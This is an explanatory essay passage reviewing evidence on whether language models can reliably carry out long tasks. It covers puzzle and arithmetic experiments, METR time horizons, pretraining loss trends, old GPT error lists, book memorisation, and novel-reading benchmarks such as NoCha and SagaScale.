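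Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper in response, dropping Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They replied that neither flaw explained the main result. With eight disks, the first error typically came at around move 40, long before a model could run out of space, and most models already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which is solvable. Other researchers found a similar limit. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, and The Decoder reports that this worked reasonably well up to seven disks but that performance collapsed at eight. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a collapse at seven or eight disks for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1.

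In the comment's most interesting experiment, models had to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. So the models knew the procedure but failed to carry it out by hand for hundreds of moves. Shojaee and colleagues object that letting a model use a program would reveal nothing about its own reasoning. That objection is fair in a dispute about whether language models reason, but it matters less for predicting what AI systems will be able to do, because a coding agent can write a program whenever one would help.

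Some such limits remain in newer models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine families of puzzles and again found sudden drops in performance, at sizes that varied by task. But *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro did well on Blocks World, one of Apple's four puzzles, and that its written working grew in proportion to the length of the plan. It did not cut its working short, as the 2025 models had.

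How much a limit matters also depends on how often people need to exceed it. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) found that models' accuracy fell abruptly as problems about networks and proofs got harder, then measured the difficulty of problems in real collections of both. Most were within the models' range, but a long tail of problems was harder.

### Running totals

Apple's puzzles test both planning and execution, which means carrying out a plan. Sinha and colleagues tried to measure execution alone. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time.

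Without written working, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models, fell below a 50% chance of a correct total within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy on each turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models lasted longer, but accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors they put in, the worse the model did at turn 100. This fits the way language models learn, since a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to follow a string of wrong answers with another. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors in it still lowered their accuracy.

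For models that answer directly, errors are not independent, and they build up faster than LeCun's formula predicts. But this effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that think before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, apparently because they worked out each turn without referring back to their old answers. Deleting the history also helped models that did not think before answering.

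Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, managed at most six. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would be making about one per 10,000 additions. The test is easier than a true chain of steps because the numbers can be added in any order. The researchers consider success on it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

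Two follow-ups in 2026 tested how well models keep track of information from step to step. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, added blocks of extra text to a similar task for the same Qwen3 models. The extra text did far more harm to a counter that the model wrote down and read back at every step than to the work within each step. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had models calculate MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a file, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. A single wrong bit would normally spoil the result, and at 99% accuracy per call the chance of finishing without an error would be only 14%. The models carried the exact values through all 196 calls, with help from repeated samples of the arithmetic.

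### A million moves, and a few hard ones

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that also relies on repeated sampling. It solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 required moves correctly with a fairly small model that had no special reasoning training. Each call gave the model only the current position and asked for one move. The software discarded answers that were badly formatted or showed other signs of trouble, and kept sampling until one answer led every other by a fixed number of votes.

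If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, voting until one answer leads by *k* votes picks the right answer with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>). When *p* is 99%, a model without voting would almost certainly make a mistake somewhere in a million moves. With a lead of three votes, the error rate falls to about one in a million per move, and the chance of completing all 20 disks is about 34%. With a lead of four, that chance is about 99%. So an unreliable model can do a very long task reliably, provided the right answer is the most likely one at every step and repeated samples do not all make the same mistake.

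On some tasks they do. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried step-by-step voting with newer models on Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, in which two rows of *n* pieces change places. The models made almost no errors on most moves, but they got a few "hard steps" wrong more than half the time, so extra votes only confirmed the wrong answer. With 14 pieces a side, GPT-5.2 with voting succeeded in every run. With 15 it never succeeded, but with 16 it succeeded in 96% of runs, because the longer puzzle happened not to include a move that this model kept getting wrong.

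Pushkin and Abbé found a partial remedy. When the votes on a move disagreed, their system had the model write the next eight moves, starting from the current position and the one before it, and then voted again. Looking ahead could reveal that a move led to trouble. GPT-5.2's success rate with 15 pieces rose from 0% to 100%, and o4-mini's with 13 pieces rose from 0% to 76%. The hard steps also differed between models, so a mixture of models might complete steps that one model cannot.

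### Does an agent have a half-life?

The research organisation METR tests AI agents on practical software and research tasks and records how long skilled people take to do them. It then estimates each agent's time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that success rates fell roughly exponentially as tasks got longer, as in radioactive decay. A model with a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve.

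If the hazard is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that does a day's work correctly half the time will get two days right a quarter of the time. High reliability requires much shorter tasks. An agent that succeeds at one-hour tasks half the time could do tasks of about 20 minutes with 80% success, nine minutes with 90%, and less than one minute with 99%. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%. The constant-hazard model predicts 19 minutes for 80%.

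Ord took this as indirect evidence that agents were not good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. It was about 50% for tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, it would have dropped to about 0.4% for 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%. People might be better at correcting their errors, though Ord cautioned that the figures combined people of different abilities, and that this would produce the same pattern.

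In February 2026, Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents do better on very long tasks than he had thought, and worse on short ones. A new analysis of METR's data had added a second parameter, *k*, to the model, which lets the hazard change during a task. The hazard falls if *k* is below 1, and the estimates were around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. Ord added that two curves that fit the data almost equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

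But the average hazard can appear to fall even when the hazard is constant within every task. If an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of the tasks and 100 minutes on the other half, its average success rate at 20 minutes is 56%. Squaring that predicts 31% at 40 minutes, but the true average is 41%, because nearly all the successes come from the easier tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the curves used in this debate can never rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

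Repeated attempts at the same task help to separate the two effects. Zhao cites a finding that in 83% of cases an agent's attempts at one of METR's tasks either all succeeded or all failed, against about 60% predicted if the attempts were independent. Much of the variation therefore lies between tasks. After allowing for this, Zhao found no good evidence that the hazard falls within a task for any model. It seemed to rise for the five strongest models in the older data. In the newer data, the result depended on whether METR had measured or only estimated the human times. A rising hazard could mean that errors compound, or just that human times understate how hard longer tasks are for AI. To tell these apart, someone would have to test agents on the same task cut to several lengths.

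### From puzzles to programs and novels

The puzzle experiments are good evidence about execution. They show that a low error rate on single steps does not guarantee a long run without mistakes, and that thinking, fresh contexts and voting can make the run far longer. But in the Tower of Hanoi every move is right or wrong, and the player always has all the information needed to choose it, which is less true of real work. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested agents on 77 long command-line tasks in 13 fields. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 37 of them, or 48%, and only 17% of all runs by 15 models passed. Those scores alone don't separate failures caused by length from failures caused by difficulty. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, still lists as an open question whether reliability on long tasks improves with scale at all.

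Building a bug-free program is like solving the puzzles in that a single error is enough to fail. But a programmer can run the program, see what breaks and go back, and the formula leaves out this kind of recovery. Voting is harder to apply to programs because MAKER counted two answers as the same only if they matched exactly, and two correct versions of a function seldom do. Some bugs also can't be traced to a single line. Two functions may each be correct on their own, but one may return a distance in miles when the other expects kilometres. The hardest errors to fix may be like the hard steps in Checkers Jumping. If a model misreads what the user asked for, it may write the same misreading into its tests, so the tests won't catch the error.

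The formula applies less well to novels. A question about why a character left home usually draws on many passages, so a reader who misses one can still answer correctly. When a model writes a novel, there is no single correct next sentence, so there is no obvious error rate to put into the formula. Some mistakes can be counted, such as a dead character who reappears, and a longer book has more room for them. But a few such mistakes need not ruin a novel, and a novel without any can still be dull.

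## Trend measurements: is scaling still working?

Experiments such as Apple's puzzles measure what models could do when tested. Sceptics and believers in scaling disagree more about future models, so both also argue from trends. The oldest trend is in how well models predict text.

### What ten times the computing buys

Developers measure how well a model predicts text by its loss, and a lower loss is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". You give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". You do the same for every token in a long text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 37% would have a loss of about 1, and at 50% the loss would be about 0.69. Loss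 calculated this way is also called log-perplexity. Pretraining is the first stage of training, on a huge body of text, and pretraining loss is the loss of a model that has been through only that stage.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, a physicist who went on to co-found Anthropic, and his colleagues found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, data or parameters (the adjustable connection strengths in a network). CoRecursive, a podcast about software, uses their charts to explain why buying more chips worked so well. For computing power the curve is

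*L* = (*C*<sub>0</sub> / *C*)<sup>*α*</sup>

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the computing power used in training, and *C*<sub>0</sub> and *α* are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Kaplan's team put *α* at about 0.05. Data and parameters follow curves of the same form, with exponents of about 0.095 and 0.076, as long as nothing else holds the model back.

With an exponent of 0.05, ten times as much computing lowers the loss by about 11%. Suppose a training run that costs $10 million produces a model with a loss of 1.00. A $100 million run would lower the loss to 0.89, and a $1 billion run to 0.79. The typical probability of the correct token would rise from 37% to 41% and then 45%. Halving the original loss would take about a million times as much computing. Later versions of the law add a floor to the loss, since nobody could predict every word of a text, and close to that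 floor each tenfold increase in computing reduces the loss even less.

The scaling law itself predicts diminishing returns, so a report of them does not refute it. Someone could refute it by training a model with more compute, data and parameters and finding that its loss was clearly above the predicted curve.

The law also doesn't predict which abilities a model will have, because loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens are easy to predict. Suppose that in some novel one token in a thousand depends on who has the wallet. If a new model raised the probability of those tokens from 10% to 90%, it would usually get the wallet's holder right where the old model usually got it wrong, but its loss would be only 0.002 lower. A slight improvement in predicting punctuation could lower the loss by the same amount. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,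 quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

### The argument about a wall

Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall. In November 2024 the idea spread to people who had believed in scaling. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media that "there is no wall".

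In February 2025 Marcus argued that pure scaling had failed. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 the same month. GPT-5 followed in August and disappointed many people who had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming".

How disappointing GPT-5 was depends on which model you compare it with. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-5 was only 3 points ahead of o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, but 24 points ahead of the original GPT-4. OpenAI had released so many models in between that no single one looked like a large advance.

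Most of those 24 points came from a change of method. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Developers train such models heavily by reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good answers. Raschka says that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the harness lets the model apply it.

The best score on Epoch's index rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models and has risen by about 14 points a year since. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI cautions that several changes came within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more computing at the time of answering, so it can't tell from the data how much each contributed. Progress sped up on three of the four measures it examined. The exception was built from WeirdML, which gives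 a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not been training their models for such conditions. If so, the faster progress may not extend to every kind of task, and a good score on programming problems would be weak evidence about novels.

The faster pace may also reflect a one-time increase. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, looked at each company separately and found that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Both may have sped up because of large-scale training in reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, each company would keep its faster pace, but there would be no reason to expect a further increase.

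### OpenAI's loss figures

Until November 2026, outsiders had to argue about pretraining without loss data because the leading companies kept it secret. Then Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's losses back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) takes a view close to pure scaling. He argues that most other methods in AI are "*harnessing* the intelligence coming from a much simpler and less interpretable process", namely training a network to predict a very large amount of text.

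According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, where a model would typically give the correct token a probability of about 50%.

The fall was very uneven. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures for METR, the organisation that measures time horizons. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast, after a break in February 2026. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate, but takes less than one at the new rate. The scaling law predicts that a company's loss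 will fall by a little less each year if it increases its computing by the same factor every year, so the acceleration needs an explanation other than steady growth in computing.

OpenAI's pretraining record partly supports the sceptics. Mowshowitz notes that the company's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models. People who said in 2025 that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled were fairly accurate.

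The stall may not mean that scaling had stopped working. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers an explanation for both the stall and the acceleration. On this account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Once it solved the technical problems, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a backlog of unused computing power within a few months. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the stall shows that large training runs are hard to carry out, but not that a successful one brings little benefit. The rapid progress would then be a period of catching up, and the rate would probably drop again. Raschka asks for a chart with training computation instead of dates on the horizontal axis, which would help to settle the question.

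Part of the pattern may also come from how OpenAI measured it. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 5% fewer tokens, each token covers more text and is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises by about 5% even if the model is equally good. An uncorrected change from 0.90 to 0.95 would hide about two years of progress at the old rate. Toby Ord, whose work on half-lives came up earlier, suspects that the whole shape of the curve could be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but points out that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

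The test set is also code from OpenAI's own codebase. Predicting this code better is relevant to whether a model can write large programs, but it is only indirect evidence that the model can follow a plot.

### Same loss, different abilities

In December, Anthropic responded with its own loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pachocki had proposed that companies use loss to set common limits on how far they go before safety research catches up, but Kaplan thinks loss is a poor basis for a limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning.

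OpenAI's own models illustrate the problem. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures that Kaplan used, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss stayed almost the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. At the pace before reasoning models, a 22-point gain would have taken nearly four years. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss can be used to estimate a minimum for its abilities but not a maximum.

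The GPT-4.5 row is the most useful for the dispute about scaling. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models and scored 10 points above GPT-4o, without the reasoning training that o1 and o3 received. So better pretraining produced a more capable model. It was disappointing because o1 had already come out and shown a larger gain from reinforcement learning.

Loss can also understate a model's capability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would assign almost no probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary text would be very high. They also list weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges, including that nobody knows how low loss can go.

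Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, used models that anyone can download to estimate how much of their progress is not reflected in pretraining loss. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, scores on Epoch's index rose about 52% as fast as the best scores for such models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Roughly half of the improvement in these models therefore came from something other than better prediction. The result was similar whether the loss was measured on code, web pages or other text, which slightly eases the worry about OpenAI's choice of test set. Ivanov is unsure whether the same is true of the leading companies' private models.

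### Do better algorithms count as scaling?

Much of the recent progress falls outside scaling, if scaling means only more computing, more data and larger networks. Faisal reports that Anthropic disclosed it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. The company was getting much more out of each operation.

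Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to find out where such gains come from. They took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. By 2025, better data had made training 12 times as efficient as in 2019, and better recipes 3.7 times. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient. Some of the gain from data came from having more of it, which is scaling in the ordinary sense, but some came from better ways of choosing what to keep.

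Patel and Han argue that the recipes still mattered, mainly because better designs made very large training runs possible at all, since training tends to break down as networks and clusters of chips grow. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, makes a related point with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token, might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and by a factor of 4 in one 100,000 times as large. A researcher who tested it only on small models would miss most of the benefit. In such cases it makes little sense to divide the progress between the algorithm and the scale.

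Marcus's claim about method depends on whether the improvements amount to the new kind of system he says is necessary. A better filter for web pages does not, and neither does mixture of experts, which is still a neural network trained to predict text. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify, because when a developer trains a model on programming problems, ordinary rule-based software runs the tests and determines which answers earn a reward. Explicit rules therefore shape the model, but only during training. The finished model has no built-in machinery for variables and no separate record of the world. Marcus can fairly say that making networks bigger was not enough by itself, though his opponents can reply that the industry got this far without the cognitive architecture he recommended.

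### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures something closer to the tasks in Marcus's bets. METR gives AI agents tasks that take humans from a few seconds to many hours and that a program can score. Agents attempt each task several times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with success rates falling as the human time rises. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

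David Rein, one of the METR researchers behind the measure, explained it in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026). His example was METR's estimate of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of November 2025. The figure is the time a skilled person would need, not how long Opus 4.5 can work before it fails. The model may need much less time.

METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on a later update, reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Two of METR's estimates fit the faster pace fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes, and Opus 4.5 had nearly five times that nine months later. If the horizon doubled every 3.5 months from then on, it would have passed 50 hours by December 2026.

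A 50% success rate is far from "reliably", the word used in the bet with Brundage. If the chance of failure per minute is constant, as Ord's first analysis assumes, a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes at 50% success falls to about an hour and a half at 80% and about four minutes at 99%, though the last figure is very uncertain. The 50% and 80% horizons had long grown at about the same rate, but for Claude Opus 4.6 and some other recent models the 50% horizon rose more, so the headline 50% figure may overstate how much more dependable agents have become.

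An agent tends to succeed at a given task every time or not at all, so a user who knows which tasks it succeeds at can rely on it more than the 50% success rate suggests. This is little help to someone who has a new program to build and can't tell in advance whether the agent will succeed.

Extrapolating to the bet takes some guesswork. Suppose a skilled programmer needs 100 working days, or 800 hours, to write a sound 10,000-line program. Starting from Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon would reach 800 hours around the start of 2028 if it doubled every 3.5 months, and in early 2030 if it doubled every seven. Raising the success rate to 90% would take almost three more doublings under the constant-failure model. These dates are close enough to the deadlines of Marcus's predictions that a different guess about the programmer's time could move them from one side of the deadlines to the other.

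How long a task takes people is only one of the things that make it hard for an agent. Meta's agents converted whole mathematics textbooks into Lean, which would take people far longer than 800 hours, though how much the software around the agents contributed is a separate question. METR's tasks also come with automatic tests of success. Nobody has an automatic test for a good novel, so the trend is weak evidence about whether a model could write one.

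### Old failures on new models

Sceptics often make their case with lists of mistakes, and anyone can test a later model on the same questions. Marcus published one such list in January 2020, in an essay on GPT-2. He typed the beginning of a passage and let the model continue it. In one passage, someone put two trophies on a table and then added another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. In another, someone left their keys in a pub and went home, and GPT-2 placed the keys on "that old genie in a little tower in England somewhere". Marcus concluded that the model's knowledge was superficial and unreliable, and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

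In *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gave nine of these prompts to an advanced version of GPT-3. By his count, it got five to seven right, depending on how strictly one marked the answers. It now gave the correct total of three trophies. He also tried similar questions, in case OpenAI had corrected Marcus's examples by hand, and found no sign that it had.

Marcus and Ernest Davis had meanwhile written a second list, this one of the original GPT-3's mistakes. In one story, a thirsty person with a cold drank cranberry juice mixed with a teaspoon of grape juice, and GPT-3 added, "You are now dead." Alexander tried six examples from this list on the newer model, which scored four and a half. It still failed on a story about two girls buying a present, in which one says that Jack already has a top. The model continued, "He will like a bottom."

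Alexander concluded only that Marcus's examples did not identify anything larger models could never do, because each flaw tended to disappear within a year or two. He stressed that this did not prove Marcus wrong, since an improved version of ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, might stop greeting the user again mid-conversation and still have nothing like human intelligence.

The test favours the newer model. Marcus had picked prompts that the older models failed, so their score on his lists was zero by construction. Language models choose their words partly at random, so GPT-2 might have got a few of the nine right on a second try, but Alexander did not run it again. He also marked the answers himself, and he sometimes reworded questions more clearly after the newer model got them wrong. These problems probably don't explain the whole improvement, but the scores exaggerate it somewhat.

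Marcus's reply, that new failures of the same kind keep turning up, has the opposite weakness. Anyone who can ask unlimited questions will find mistakes in almost any system, even one that is right 99.9% of the time. The examples are stronger evidence when they are easy to find and involve things the model can explain well. For instance, o3 made illegal chess moves in 2025, five years after Marcus's first list.

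A fairer test would fix the questions in advance and compare the error rates of an older and a newer model. Tang and colleagues came close to this with their texts about objects in boxes. One kind of error had almost disappeared in the newer, larger model, which still made another kind more than a quarter of the time.

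## Controlled tests of reading a whole novel

A model may have learned about a novel in training, so fixing the test questions in advance is not enough. Marcus and Brundage guard against this in their bet by calling for new novels, and researchers who test models on whole books have had to find their own ways to do so.

### Books that models know by heart

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a book four commercial models could write out from memory. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word, Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.8%, and Grok 3 70.3%. GPT-4.1 reproduced only 4%, but it refused to continue after the first chapter, so its figure is a poor guide to what it has memorised. The researchers mainly chose books that another model was known to have memorised, yet most attempts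 recovered 10% of the text or less. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that some downloadable models have also memorised much more book text than people had realised.

A model can often pass a test on a book by remembering a plot summary, without remembering the exact words. Changing the characters' names doesn't solve this problem. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo, when shown excerpts from novels in which other researchers had swapped the names, recognised the originals and pointed out the changes. This casts doubt on a result from the WHODUNIT test, described in *Watson & Holmes* (2026). GPT-4o read mysteries by writers such as Agatha Christie and Arthur Conan Doyle, with a median length of about 220 pages, and named the culprit in 84% of them. Its score fell by only 1% to 3% when the names were changed,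 but it may have recognised the books rather than solved the mysteries.

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, tested whether GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize books better from the text or from memory. The models wrote very detailed plot summaries of 25 classics, from the *Iliad* to *Mrs. Dalloway*. For each book, they wrote five summaries from only the title and author, and five from the full text, with an instruction not to use anything they already knew about the book. A model judge (a language model that grades other models' output) then compared every summary from memory with every summary from the text. This gave 25 comparisons per book, so scores could range from −25, if the judge always preferred the summary from the text, to 25, if it always preferred the one from memory.

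On average, both models wrote better summaries from the full text than from memory, and many books scored below −20. But for *The Count of Monte Cristo*, at nearly half a million words, some combinations of writer and judge produced a score above 20, in favour of memory. Summaries from memory also did better in most cases for *Ulysses* and, when Gemini wrote the summaries, for *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy*. This may be partly because models make poorer use of the middle of a very long text. The Decoder quotes Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind explaining that the more attention a model gives to one token, the less it has for the others. That could explain the result for *Monte Cristo* but is unlikely to explain the one for *Hamlet*, which is far shorter than most novels.

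The judges had to choose the more complete summary, so one that added invented events could have won. Fu and colleagues read samples for four of the odd cases and mostly agreed with the judges, though they also found that some of Gemini's full-text summaries of Dante were incomplete. It is still surprising that summaries written from memory won, because a model given the full text could also use its memory.

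In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for 150 older novels with nine models, including the newer GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models had only a title and an author, they wrote summaries a little over half as long as when they had the text. The researchers also matched each summary sentence to the chapters it described, and found that the models gave more weight to the ends of novels than Wikipedia's human editors did. This difference in emphasis does not necessarily make the models' summaries inaccurate.

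### Three remedies

Researchers can use books published after the developer collected the model's training data. They can keep their questions private so that no developer trains on them. They can also run a closed-book control, in which the model answers the same questions without the text, to see how many it gets right from memory or by guessing.

None of these methods is perfect. A novel that was new in 2023, or at least its reviews, may well be in the data of a model trained in 2026. Outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes. A closed-book control can miss knowledge from training that the model can use only when given the text.

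*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) follows the first approach by collecting newly published fiction, news and code. But it measures only how well a model predicts the text, so a good score, like a low pretraining loss, doesn't show whether the model has followed the plot.

### True and false claims about recent novels

NoCha, short for "A Novel Challenge", uses mostly new books and private questions. Karpinska and colleagues recruited 23 people who had read novels published in 2023 or 2024 to write pairs of nearly identical claims about those books, one true and one false. The test has 1,001 pairs about 67 books, four of them classics and the rest new. The books average about 98,500 words.

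NoCha's website gives an example from the novel *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that Nusis, despite her skills as an "Apoth", cannot work out what type of portal a certain "reagents key" opens, and the false claim is that she can. According to the reader who wrote the explanation, the object is actually a cure for poisoning, so there is no portal to identify. To understand this, a reader has to connect the scene in which Nusis fails with what the book reveals about the object.

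The model receives the whole book and one claim at a time. The claims come in pairs, one true and one false, and the model earns credit for a pair only if it judges both correctly. Random guessing therefore scores 25%, and a model that called every claim true would score zero despite getting half the answers right.

In 2024 GPT-4o had the highest score on NoCha, 55.8%, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 48.1%. Every model with downloadable weights scored below 25%. These models are now obsolete, but their results still help show which questions are hard. In a sample of 121 pairs, readers judged that one or two sentences of the book were enough to settle 12%, a longer passage was enough for 40%, and the other 48% required reasoning over the whole book. The models averaged 59.8% on pairs that depended on a sentence or two and 41.6% on those that depended on the whole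 book. GPT-4 Turbo had a perfect score on a popular test of finding one planted sentence in a text of similar length, but scored only 40.2% on NoCha.

The models also had to explain their verdicts. Karpinska and colleagues found that the explanations were often inaccurate even when the verdicts were right, so the scores overstate how well the models understood the books.

The human score of 97.4% is not directly comparable with GPT-4o's 55.8%, because it counts single claims rather than pairs. It comes from six books, for which a second reader judged 152 claims and agreed with the original label on 148. If errors are independent, 97.4% of claims corresponds to about 95% of pairs, and GPT-4o's 55.8% of pairs corresponds to about 75% of claims, so people were far ahead on either measure.

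Newer figures are hard to compare with these. *ClueWeaver* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 64.9% on NoCha for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60.4% for GPT-5 nano. These scores are higher than GPT-4o's, but they appear to count single claims, for which guessing gives 50%. Both models are also small and cheap, so their scores are weak evidence of what the leading models of 2026 can do.

### Whole books against searching

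*SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) relies on the closed-book control instead of new books. The researchers collected 103 novels, 77 in English and 26 in Chinese, some more than half a million tokens long. A language model wrote questions from online plot summaries and passages from the books, and another model with web access checked the answers. Four leading models then tried the questions without the books, and the researchers threw out every question that any of the four got right. Of 11,584 questions, 1,124 passed all the checks. On those, the best score any model got without the book was 11.7%.

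With the full text, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 79.6% correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 72.1%. Du and colleagues also tried retrieval, in which software picks out passages that seem relevant and the model sees only those. In the stronger version, the model could search the book up to eight times before answering. The best score with this method was 64.8%, by Claude Opus 4, and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped to 60.6%. The researchers checked 100 of the questions by hand and found errors in five, so even a perfect reader would probably score only about 95%.

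When given the full text, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, also answered these questions about as accurately for long books as for short ones, while the other models that could take in a million tokens did worse on longer books.

*Storyline Trees* (Ou and Lapata, 2026) seems to contradict the result on retrieval. Its software splits a novel into scenes, groups these under broader storylines, and lets the model look up scenes as needed. Two Qwen3 models answered questions about novels better this way than by reading straight through. But when a book was too long for these models, the straight reading covered only part of it. The two findings are consistent if models that can take in a whole book and use it well do best by reading everything, while weaker models do better with retrieval.

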